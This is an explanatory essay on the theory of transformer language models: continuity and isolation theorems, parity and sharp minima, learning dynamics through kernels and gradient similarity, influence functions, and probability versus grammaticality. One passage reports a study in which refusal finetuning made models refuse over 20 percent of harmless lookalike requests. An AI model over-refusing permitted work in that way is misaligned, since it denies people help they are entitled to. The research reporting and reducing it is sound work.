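Continuity limits which patterns a single model can learn. Pasten and colleagues say a model eventually learns an infinite sequence of symbols if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next symbol the highest probability, by at least some fixed margin. One of their examples compares a sequence of all zeros with 1010010001…, where each run of zeros is one longer than the last. Ones make up about 4 percent of the second sequence's first 1,000 digits, but only 0.14 percent of its first million.

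Suppose a model has learned the all-zeros sequence. Far into the other sequence, just before each 1, the context ends in 0 and differs from a string of zeros in only a tiny fraction of positions. By the continuity theorem, the model's prediction there must be almost the same as it would be after all zeros, so it wrongly predicts 0 by a clear margin every time. A transformer of this kind therefore cannot eventually learn both sequences.

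The general result, the isolation theorem, is that a model that eventually learns one sequence cannot learn any other sequence sufficiently close to it, unless the two differ in only finitely many places. For any finite set of periodic sequences, some transformer can learn them all, but no transformer can learn every periodic sequence. For example, a transformer that has learned the all-zeros sequence cannot learn the sequence with a 1 after every *k* zeros when *k* is large enough.

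A model could avoid this limit by becoming less certain as the text grows. If its margin shrank towards zero, its top prediction could in principle be right for both sequences, but sampling from its predicted probabilities would then often give the wrong digit.

### Tests on language models

To see whether continuity matters at ordinary lengths, Pasten and colleagues gave a range of language models 190 zeros, with an instruction to complete the sequence with 0s and 1s. They changed some of the zeros to ones at random, but never the last digit, and tried 100 variants for each proportion of changes. Changing one digit never changed any model's top prediction. Changing nine digits, about 5 percent of the sequence, still never changed the prediction for nearly all the models, though Microsoft's phi-4 was one exception.

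These results fit the theorem but are weak evidence that it explains the behaviour. After 181 zeros and nine scattered ones, 0 is still a sensible guess, so even a model that easily notices single digits would probably predict it. The test also counted only changes in the top prediction, so it could have missed smaller shifts in probability.

Changes near the end of the sequence altered the prediction most often, and changes near the start had almost no effect. The theorem does not predict this difference. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out that causal masking gives early tokens more routes to the output than late ones, because every later position can pass their information on. They attribute the influence of late tokens to training, which teaches the attention layers to favour recent text.

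Pasten and colleagues also ran the test with the attention scores multiplied by a number that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This keeps the attention weights from spreading out as the text gets longer, and it means the theorem no longer applies. The predictions became much more sensitive to changed digits. This supports the idea that averaging had kept them stable, although the added sensitivity may also have come from disrupting a trained model by changing its attention.

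A test on computer code avoids the problem with the zeros, because the correct answer changes. Pasten and colleagues prepared 100 Python functions in two versions, one valid and one with a syntax error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. The models had to answer 1 for valid code and 0 for invalid code. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 changed its answer between versions for only 21 percent of the functions, and phi-4 gave the same answer every time. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models changed their answers more often. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better but still gave both versions the same answer at least 20 percent of the time.

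All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The test also cannot distinguish dilution by averaging from an inability to recognise syntax errors. Models of similar design performed differently, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

The third experiment used periodic sequences, in which a 1 followed each run of zeros and every run had the same length. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, continued the pattern correctly when the period was short but failed beyond a critical period, as we would expect from the isolation theorem. With ten repetitions of the pattern in the prompt, most other models also had a critical period, though two small Gemma models did not show one in the range tested. Llama 2's critical period grew with the number of repetitions in the prompt, presumably because more examples helped the model identify the pattern. Continuity does not explain this improvement,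 because repeating a pattern leaves the proportion of ones about the same.

### When rounding makes two contexts identical

A network can amplify a small difference between two vectors until it produces different answers, unless rounding removes the difference first. Language models often run on number formats that keep only two or three significant digits, so vectors that are close enough round to the same vector, and every later step gives the same result for both.

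Barbero and colleagues use the term "representational collapse" for when two different contexts approach the same vector. They proved that this happens when one context is a copy of the other with its last token repeated, as with 100 ones and 101 ones. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two such strings of ones was close to the rounding limit at a length of about 50. The vectors stayed apart up to greater lengths when the digits varied, and adding a comma after every third digit also kept them well separated.

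They also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a single 0. It began answering 1 when the string reached a length of about 300. Adding a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably. The network could apparently still use the 0 when the prompt drew more attention to it.

The proof is narrower than the continuity theorem. It covers only a repeated last token, and it assumes that the effect of position shrinks to zero with distance. Pasten and colleagues object that standard models do not meet this assumption. Their own theorem does not need it and allows changes at any position except the last.

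### Parity and sharp minima

Dilution should do the most harm when the answer depends on every token. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity as the chance that flipping one random bit changes the answer. Multiplying that chance by the string's length gives the average sensitivity, the average number of positions where a flip would change the answer. The average sensitivity is 1 at any length when the answer is the first bit, grows with the square root of the length when the answer is the majority bit, and equals the length, its maximum, when the answer is parity.

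Hahn points out that parity arises in language when phrases such as "it is not the case that" pile up in front of a claim. Changing a single symbol to add or remove a "not" reverses the correct answer, but Hahn's bound implies that this change has less and less effect on an encoder's output as the string grows.

Transformers can still compute parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a two-layer encoder by hand so that it gives the right answer at every length. The probability it assigns to that answer falls towards one half as the strings get longer, as Hahn's bound requires. They prevented this fall by adding layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. This works at all lengths only without the small constant that programmers normally add to avoid dividing by zero. Without it, the network can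 magnify arbitrarily small differences, so Hahn's bound no longer applies.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that can, using ordinary softmax attention and causal masking. The numbers it uses to encode position grow without limit as the text gets longer, so the continuity theorem does not cover it.

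But weights that have been proven to exist may be very hard to reach by training, and Chiang and Cholak's transformers failed to learn parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this through the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is lower than at all nearby settings, and it is sharp if a slight change to the weights raises the loss steeply.

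Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, its weights must sit in a sharp minimum when inputs are long. To compute parity on long strings, for example, the network has to magnify tiny differences between vectors, and a small random change to the weights usually destroys this magnification. Weights that compute very sensitive functions therefore occupy only a tiny part of weight space, which helps explain why networks with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity.

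Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For less sensitive functions, including majority and the first bit, sharpness was far lower and hardly rose with length. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

The difficulty disappeared when the transformer wrote out intermediate results. It gave the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so each answer depended only on the previous answer and one new bit. Sharpness stayed low even with about 300 bits.

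The theorem applies to encoders with very long inputs, and it describes where the loss minima are, not the path training takes. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether causal masking changes the result. The theorem also doesn't imply that a single "not" is hard to learn. If a sentence's meaning depends on one negation and a few other words, its sensitivity stays small however much text surrounds it. Parity is a better model for long chains of negations, which people rarely write.

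### One "not" in short and long contexts

The continuity theorem compares contexts of equal length, so it does not directly cover "The door is open" and "The door is not open", where inserting "not" moves every later word to a new position. It applies to "The door is now open so" and "The door is not open so", which differ in one position out of six, or 17 percent. But it guarantees similar predictions for these two only if the model's δ is large enough to allow a change of that size. If "not" has little effect on a model's predictions in a sentence this short, the cause is more likely to be what the model learned from its training text.

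In a document of 2,000 tokens, the same replacement changes only 0.05 percent of the context. How much influence the word can keep depends on its attention score. Chiang and Cholak's analysis of a transformer that looks for the first bit gives a simple formula. If one position's score exceeds the scores of all n − 1 others by *c*, its share of the attention is

e^*c* / (e^*c* + n − 1)

For three context lengths, the shares are:

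| Lead in score (*c*) | 6 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 97% | 7% | 0.015% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% | 2% |

With a lead of 10, a single "not" can dominate an attention layer in a document of 2,000 tokens. The theorem holds because, for any fixed lead, its share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the text grows. But the theorem applies separately to each setting of the weights, and training can increase the lead, so 2,000 tokens may be enough to force nearly equal predictions from one model but not from another.

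Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how fast the influence of early text fades. Each comparison placed two different prompts before the same passage of human writing, so any remaining difference in the network's vectors had to come from the prompts. The pairs ranged from sentences with one word replaced to unrelated sentences. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.55 to 1/t^0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference at 1,024 tokens is about a twelfth of what it was at 16, compared with a sixty-fourth if it shrank in proportion to 1/t.

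Xiang also proved a bound similar to that of Qiao and colleagues, but its constant is too large for the bound to be useful for trained networks at these lengths. The difference faded more slowly in untrained networks, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. In these networks, the tokens after the prompt pick up information about it and pass it on, but training suppresses much of this. The fading in trained models is therefore partly learned. It may often be harmless, because one word in an opening sentence rarely matters hundreds of tokens later in ordinary prose.

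An opening instruction, by contrast, should keep its effect. When Xiang gave the instruction extra attention that grew slowly with the length of the text, the models followed it more often but predicted text slightly worse. They also repeated the instruction in their answers more often.

Even when two contexts lead to similar predictions at every step, a long continuation can have quite different probabilities after each. If each of 20 tokens is 10 percent more likely after one context than after the other, the whole continuation is 6.7 times as likely. The continuity theorem compares predictions made with the same weights, so it doesn't limit how much training on one sentence can change the probability of another.

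## How one training step changes the probability of other sentences

Training changes the weights, which slightly changes the probability of nearly every sentence, including sentences that weren't in the training text. If the change in the weights is small, we can calculate how much the probability of any sentence rises or falls.

### Error signal, kernel and softmax

Suppose a model trains on a context u followed by the token y, and we want to know how this affects its predictions after another context, o. Gradient descent works out how the log-probability of y would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses form the gradient, and the weights move a short distance along it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect on the other context as a product of three factors:

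Δ log P(· | o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u, y)

The left side is a list with one change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary, and η is the step size.

The error signal G is the model's probabilities after u, minus a list that has 1 for the token y and 0 for every other token. If the model gave y a probability of 0.10, the entry for y is −0.90, and the entry for each other token is its probability. If the model already predicts y with near certainty, G is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the example.

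K is the kernel, which measures how much the predictions after u and o depend on the same weights. Let J(x) be a table of how much each logit after context x would change if we changed each weight slightly. The training step changes the weights by −η J(u)ᵀ G(u, y), where ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns. Multiplying this by J(o) gives the resulting change in the logits after o, so K is J(o) J(u)ᵀ. If the two contexts used entirely separate weights, K would be zero and training on one would not affect the other.

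A is the softmax term, which converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities after o, from each token's logit change. A token's probability therefore rises only if its logit change is above this average, and no probability changes if all the logits rise by the same amount.

The formula leaves out terms proportional to η², which are negligible when the step is small. It also covers only one trained token and one observed position. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis, gives a version for whole texts that adds up the contributions of all the trained tokens at each observed position. Every word in a training sentence can therefore affect the prediction of every word in another sentence.

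### One step on "The door is open"

A small constructed example shows how the network can link the probability of "open" after "The door is" to its probability after "The door is not", which the chain rule did not do. The example has only two tokens, "open" and "other", and only their unembeddings can change. The hidden embeddings after the two contexts have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, and "open" has a probability of 0.10 after both. The model takes one training step on "open" after "The door is", with a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple.

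1. The error signal is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for "open" and 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 for "other".
2. The step adds 0.90 times the first context's hidden embedding to the unembedding of "open", and subtracts the same amount from that of "other".
3. After "The door is", the hidden embedding's inner product with itself is 1. The logit of "open" rises by 0.90 and that of "other" falls by 0.90, which moves the difference between them by 1.80.
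4. After "The door is not", the inner product with the first hidden embedding is 0.9. The logits move by 0.81 each way, and the difference moves by 1.62.
5. The difference was originally ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.20. It is now −0.40 in the first context and −0.58 in the second, so the softmax gives "open" probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.36.

The model trained only on the affirmative, but "open" became almost as likely after "not". In this example the kernel is just the cosine between the hidden embeddings, multiplied by the identity matrix. The spillover would be very different with other cosines:

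| Cosine between the hidden embeddings | P("open") after the second context |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.04 |

These results are exact. The three-factor formula predicts that the log-probability of "open" in the second context will rise by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 ≈ 1.46, which would raise the probability to 0.43 instead of the exact 0.36. With a step size of 0.1, the formula and the exact calculation both give a probability of 0.116.

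In a real network the other weights change too, so the hidden embeddings move and every layer contributes to the kernel. We can still expect contexts with similar hidden embeddings to share much of what the model learns about the next token, unless changes in other layers offset this.

### Which answers rise with a trained answer

Ren and Sutherland tested their account by finetuning models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 prompts from two public dialogue collections, each with a preferred response. For 500 of these prompts, they then tracked how the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response changed during training, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes:

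- The trained response became more probable throughout.
- Rephrased versions of it rose at first and fell later. So did the rejected responses to the same prompt, although training never used them.
- Scrambled versions of the trained response fell from the start.
- Preferred responses to other prompts in the training set kept rising, though more slowly than the correct response.

Ren attributes these curves to two opposing effects. The kernel raises the probability of responses that resemble the trained one, but the trained response also gains probability at the expense of all the others. As the model learns the response, the error signal shrinks until the first effect no longer outweighs the second, and the probabilities of the rephrasings begin to fall.

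The scrambled responses contain the same words as the trained one, but their probability did not increase. Sharing words is therefore not enough for training on one string to raise the probability of another. We would expect this from an autoregressive model, because scrambling changes the context before each word.

The probability of the answers to other prompts kept rising because they resembled the trained response and because the model was also training on them as answers to their own prompts. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this contributes to hallucination, since a model may answer question A with a phrase it learned from the answer to question B. They also warn that similarity under the kernel need not match similarity in meaning. Two texts written by the same language model can be very similar by this measure even when their content is unrelated.

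The evidence for the kernel's role here is mostly indirect. Ren and Sutherland chose the responses by rules of thumb, such as the number of edits between a response and the trained one, and used the apparent similarity to explain the curves. In a more direct test, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* finetuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models then refused most harmful requests, but also more than 20 percent of harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The kernel between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout training and changed little.

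The researchers then added a stage before the refusal training that pushed apart the network's internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt. The resulting models refused fewer harmless prompts and remained about as safe. This supports the idea that the kernel caused the spillover, but the extra stage also taught the models to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which could have helped in other ways. The researchers measured the kernel's overall size, which has no sign. In the door example, cosines of 0.9 and −0.9 would give kernels of the same size, although training would raise the probability of "open" in one case and lower it in the other.

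### Gradient similarity

For two whole texts, the three factors combine into a simple expression. If g(A) and g(B) are the gradients of the texts' log-probabilities, a small step on A changes the log-probability of B by about

η g(A) · g(B)

The step raises A's log-probability by η times the squared length of g(A). The change in B's log-probability depends on the lengths of the two gradients and on the cosine between them, which is their gradient similarity. In the door example the gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, so for a small step the log-probability in the second context rises 90 percent as much as in the first.

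The inner product of the two gradients is the same in either order. So from the same starting weights and with the same small learning rate, a step on a denial changes the log-probability of the affirmative by as much as a step on the affirmative changes the log-probability of the denial. The two effects can differ only if the steps are larger, the starting weights differ, or the training method adjusts the gradient, as practical methods do.

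In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured gradient similarity for 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They cut each document off after 2,000 tokens and made six altered versions. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The others replaced about 5 percent of the characters at random, dropped about 5 percent of the words, or capitalised every other character. For each model, they computed the gradient of the average loss per token with respect to all the weights. They compared each document's gradient with those of its altered versions and, as a baseline, with those of unrelated English documents.

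In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated document was, and some were further away. The gradients mostly reflected superficial features such as language and capitalisation, so an English article's gradient was more similar to that of an English article on another subject than to that of its own translation. In the stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated documents were.

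Kazdan and colleagues also tracked how well gradient similarity could distinguish altered versions from unrelated documents during training. At first it did little better than chance. It then improved, and larger models reached a given accuracy in fewer steps. With greater size and more training, gradients thus appear to depend less on wording and more on meaning, so the effect of paraphrases in the training data becomes more like that of exact copies.

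They explain the shift by splitting the gradient of a text x with meaning z into three parts:

g(x) = μ + δ(z) + ξ(x)

All documents share the first part, μ. Texts with the same meaning share the semantic part, δ, while the surface part, ξ, depends on the wording. Let ρ be the semantic part's share of the average squared length of the gradient after removing μ. If the surface parts of two texts are unrelated, the expected gradient similarity is about ρ for texts with the same meaning and about zero for unrelated texts. The measured rise in similarity then means that ρ grows with capability.

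The surface parts of a translation and its original may well be nearly unrelated, but those of a sentence and its negation almost certainly aren't. To extend the model to this case, let *s* be the similarity of the two semantic parts and *r* that of the two surface parts. If the semantic and surface parts are unrelated to each other, the total similarity is

ρ*s* + (1 − ρ)*r*

Suppose a translation has *s* = 1 and *r* = 0. A negation might have *s* = 0.5, because it keeps the topic but reverses the claim, and *r* = 0.9. With these invented values, the similarity to the original sentence would be:

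| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Negation | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Training a weak model on the sentence would raise the probability of its negation much more than that of its translation, and a strong model would show the reverse. But the negation would still become a good deal more likely in the strong model, because being about the same door is also a similarity in meaning.

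Kazdan and colleagues tested only alterations meant to preserve meaning, with no negated versions, so their experiment gives no value for *s*. A model whose gradients depended on a sentence's topic but not on whether it was negated could have produced the same results.

### Influence functions

Gradient similarity describes the effect of one more training step. An influence function addresses a larger counterfactual: how would the loss on one text differ if training had run to the end without another text? The loss of a text is minus its log-probability, often averaged over tokens. Retraining a large model once for every document is not feasible, so the influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

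I(A, B) = g(B)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(A)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights move in different directions. In directions where the loss curves steeply, removing one text moves the weights little, because a larger move would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The inverse, H⁻¹, therefore counts these directions less and flatter directions more. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves the inner product of the two gradients.

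The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. For a large model, H is also far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the texts that these methods single out are relevant to what a model has learned. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern involved negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. In standard English, "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not.

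The largest model gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 86 percent of such minimal pairs. Without the relevant training sentences, this fell to 54 percent, close to chance. For pairs that only the full model got right, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten training sentences whose influence score for the correct sentence most exceeded their score for the incorrect one.

With the best approximation, about half of the top ten sentences for negative polarity items showed the pattern. The share was 86 percent for restrictions on quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the remaining sentences contained part of the pattern, such as a negation without a polarity item. The models seem to have learned partly from related constructions, which is the kind of sharing the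 kernel describes.

For negative polarity items and reflexives, the ranking worked poorly when it used only the correct sentence. This is probably because "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" share so much wording that most of what influences one also influences the other. The researchers could see what the model had learned about "not" only after subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence.

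Influence scores were less informative about facts. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both things a fact connects, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds mentioned only one of them. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models could often give the right answer without them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and influence scores can change with the random choices in training.

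### Shared words, word order and influence

If the probabilities of sentences moved together only because the sentences share words, a simple search for matching words should find the most influential texts. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared influence with word matching in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They gave 100 prompts to six language models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. For each prompt and its answer, they ranked 100,000 training documents once by influence and once by BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

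For OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents by influence and the top 100 by shared words had 11 percent in common, compared with about 0.1 percent expected for unrelated rankings. Of the top 100 by shared words, 34 percent were among the 1,000 most influential, and 28 percent of the 100 most influential were in the top 1,000 by shared words. Word overlap therefore helps identify influential documents but misses most of them. Agreement between the rankings ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt.

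When Anders and colleagues left out the Hessian and used plain gradients, the overlap was only 1 percent. This may reflect the size of the gradients more than their direction, because a plain inner product favours documents with unusually large gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this by scaling all gradients to the same length, and Kazdan and colleagues by using cosines. This difference in method may explain why the low overlap seems to conflict with the finding that the gradients of weak models follow surface features.

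BM25 ignores word order, which matters a lot to an autoregressive model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) measured the influence of artificial training sequences on a prompt and its completion. Influence was consistently high when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and lower in the reverse order. In a model with 52 billion parameters, reversing the English and Mandarin parts of a sequence cut its influence at least tenfold. A text can therefore share words and meaning with a sentence but have little effect on its probability, because the model learns to predict what comes next, not what came before.

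*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that influence scores may also look superficial because measuring influence on a single example favours training texts with similar words or syntax. It instead proposes measuring influence on a direction inside the network that represents a concept. But the correlation between similar sentences depends on the influence on single sentences. If that influence follows wording, training on one sentence will change the probability of similarly worded sentences more than that of others.

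### Losses that vary together

We can disturb a trained model's weights slightly and see which losses rise and fall together, instead of training on one text and observing another. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) do this in *The Loss Kernel* by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring those that keep the overall loss low. For each pair of inputs, the loss kernel is the covariance of their losses across these samples. A high value means that the same changes to the weights tend to raise or lower both losses.

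This covariance is closely related to gradient similarity. If the disturbances were very small and equally likely in every direction, the covariance would be proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. Keeping the overall loss low restricts the directions in which the weights can move, much as the Hessian does in an influence function, but the method doesn't need to compute or invert a Hessian.

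Adam and colleagues first tested a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. The losses on two problems of the same kind often varied together, but the covariance between the losses on an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero, as we would expect if the network had solved the tasks with separate weights.

In an image classifier, the same method showed that images of related things, such as different breeds of dog, tended to have correlated losses, but some of the closest matches shared only a colour, texture or layout. This pattern of correlations was absent at the start of training. It first separated animals from objects and later separated smaller groups such as dogs, so early in training the network treated large groups of inputs alike.

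Neither test used natural language. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the same idea to individual tokens in a language model and defines influence as minus the covariance of two losses. In principle, this method could directly compare "open" in "The door is open" with "open" in its negation, without training on either sentence.

### What changes over many steps

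The formula for one step holds the kernel and the error signal fixed, but both change as training continues. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* illustrates the changing error signal with a small network that sorts points into three classes. When a point had the wrong label, the network's prediction for it first moved towards the correct class, because the network was also training on nearby points with correct labels. As the network learned those points, their error signals shrank, and it then memorised the wrong label. Similarly, a sentence that is an exception to its neighbours may at first get probabilities that suit the neighbours better.

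Ren assumes that the kernel changes more slowly, or at least that the ranking of which examples affect each other most stays about the same. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, this held after roughly the first 30 passes through the data. Training on a 4 kept affecting predictions for 9s more than for most other digits. The assumption also fits the stable kernel in the refusal experiments. But if language models' gradients shift from wording towards meaning during pretraining, as Kazdan and colleagues found, the assumption cannot hold for the whole of pretraining. A kernel measured early in pretraining may then be of little use for predicting spillover later.

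The terms proportional to η² can also add up over thousands of steps, and Ren leaves their long-term effects for future work. Practical training methods usually average recent gradients and rescale the update to each weight, which further complicates the analysis. When training lowers a response's probability, as preference training does, the softmax can make even the desired responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

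Further training can undo an unwanted spillover. In the door example, suppose training alternates between steps on "open" after "The door is" and steps on "other" after "The door is not". For every 1.80 units that a step on the first context moves that context's logits, it moves the second context's logits by 1.62, so only a tenth of the movement separates the contexts. The model needs about fifty such rounds to give "open" a probability of at least 0.9 after the first context and at most 0.1 after the second. If the hidden embeddings had a cosine of zero, six rounds would be enough. A real network may separate the contexts much sooner because it can also learn to move the hidden embeddings apart, which the example does not allow.

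## Measurements on finished models

A model's weights and probabilities are fixed once training ends, but researchers can still compute the log-probabilities of many sentences and check which ones are high or low together. This works even for models that are far too expensive to retrain.

### Message and error as joint causes

Hu and colleagues begin with how text comes about. A writer has a message, m, and either expresses it according to the rules of the language (G = 1) or makes an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s is then

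P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m)

where Σ means the sum over all messages and both values of G. For simplicity, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as different messages, although they describe the same event. A string is ungrammatical if it is not the correct wording of any message.

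Errors mostly produce strings that are close to the correct one. Let ε be the small probability of an error, and K the number of different errors a writer could make at each step. If a writer makes an error, the probability of ending up with a particular string that is *d* errors away from the correct one is about

P(s | m, G = 0) ≈ (1 − ε)/K × (ε/K)^(*d* − 1)

With an ε of 1 percent and a K of 10, each further error makes the string a thousand times less likely.

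Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that begin with "The" or "A", continue with "moon" or "moons", and end with "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. The ungrammatical string "A moon emerge" is one error from "A moon emerges" and two errors from each of the other two, so it most likely expresses the message about a single, unspecified moon.

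A sentence's meaning can affect its probability more than a grammatical error does. People write about one moon far more often than about several, and GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge".

### Why the probabilities within a pair are correlated

Take a minimal pair in which s is correct and s′ expresses the same message with one error. If errors are rare and about equally common for all messages, the sum simplifies to

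log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A depends on K and on how probable the neighbouring messages are, and Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Both lines contain log P(m), so a common message raises both log-probabilities and a rare message lowers both.

The earlier example about Cordelia shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that one error makes a string a thousand times less likely, and that the probabilities are as follows (the values are invented):

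| Message | "went" | "go" instead of "went" |
|---|---|---|
| He went to the store | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Cordelia went to the store | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The correct sentence is more probable in each row. But "He go to the store" is a hundred times as probable as "Cordelia went to the store".

The strength of the correlation depends on how much the log probabilities of messages vary compared with the effects of errors. If log P(m) has a standard deviation of 10 across pairs, and the drop in log probability from an error has a standard deviation of 3 and is uncorrelated with log P(m), the correlation is 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96.

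Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for Chinese. Some of the pairs were deliberately implausible in meaning, so the test also covered uncommon messages. The log-probabilities of the correct and faulty sentences were strongly positively correlated in both languages and for all the models.

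They also predicted that the correlation would be weaker for pairs that differ more in meaning. To measure this difference, they used a separate network trained to represent meaning to turn each sentence into a vector, then sorted the pairs into ten groups by the cosine distance between their vectors. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

These results fit the account, but even a model based only on word frequencies would show a strong correlation, because paired sentences have about the same length and share most of their words. A long sentence full of rare words has a low log-probability with or without an error. Pairs that are further apart in meaning probably share fewer words, so word overlap could also explain the weaker correlation among them.

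A more specific test compares log-probabilities with human judgements. In earlier studies, people had rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. Subtracting one rating from the other within a pair should remove the effect of the message and leave the effect of the error. Subtracting the log-probabilities should do the same. Hu and colleagues found that the two differences were correlated in English and in Chinese.

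They had first dropped the quarter of pairs with the most dissimilar wording. One of the original pairs matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", which is not a plausible mistake for someone describing apples. Among the remaining English pairs, the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. The Chinese pairs showed no clear trend, possibly because the difference in meaning varied less from pair to pair or because the vectors represented Chinese meanings poorly.

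### Sentences without a partner

If we compare a correct sentence with an unrelated faulty one, their messages no longer cancel out. By the equations above, the correct sentence is more probable only if

log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > log ε − log K

where m₁ is the message of the correct sentence and m₂ that of the faulty one. The right side is negative, so when both messages come from the same distribution, the correct sentence wins more than half the time. How much more depends on how widely messages vary in probability.

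The usual measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If an error again divides the probability by a thousand, and log P(m) follows a normal distribution, the AUC would be:

| Standard deviation of log P(m) | AUC for unrelated sentences |
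|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.60 |

In all four cases the correct sentence would still win every comparison within a pair.

Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English collections and tested how well five scores separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. The scores were the log-probability, its average per token, and three others that corrected for sentence length, word frequency, or both. Averaging over tokens helped somewhat, but no score reached an AUC above 0.75 with either GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. Within pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, the same models gave the correct sentence the higher score about 80 percent of the time.

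Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, had already objected to testing models by comparing pairs of sentences, a test on which Jennifer Hu and colleagues had reported near-perfect performance. Leivada and colleagues argue that whether a sentence breaks a rule does not depend on any other sentence, and the people in these studies had judged sentences one at a time. If probability is informative about grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For two versions of GPT-3, the best possible threshold classified only 60 and 58 percent of the sentences correctly, because the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily.

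Hu and colleagues accept the overlap but reject the conclusion. Their equations imply that a threshold would fail even for a model that had learned the grammar perfectly, because messages differ so much in probability. They also argue that a fair test has to suit its subject, just as nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is also a problem, because a model could follow the rules of English without having encountered the word "grammatical".

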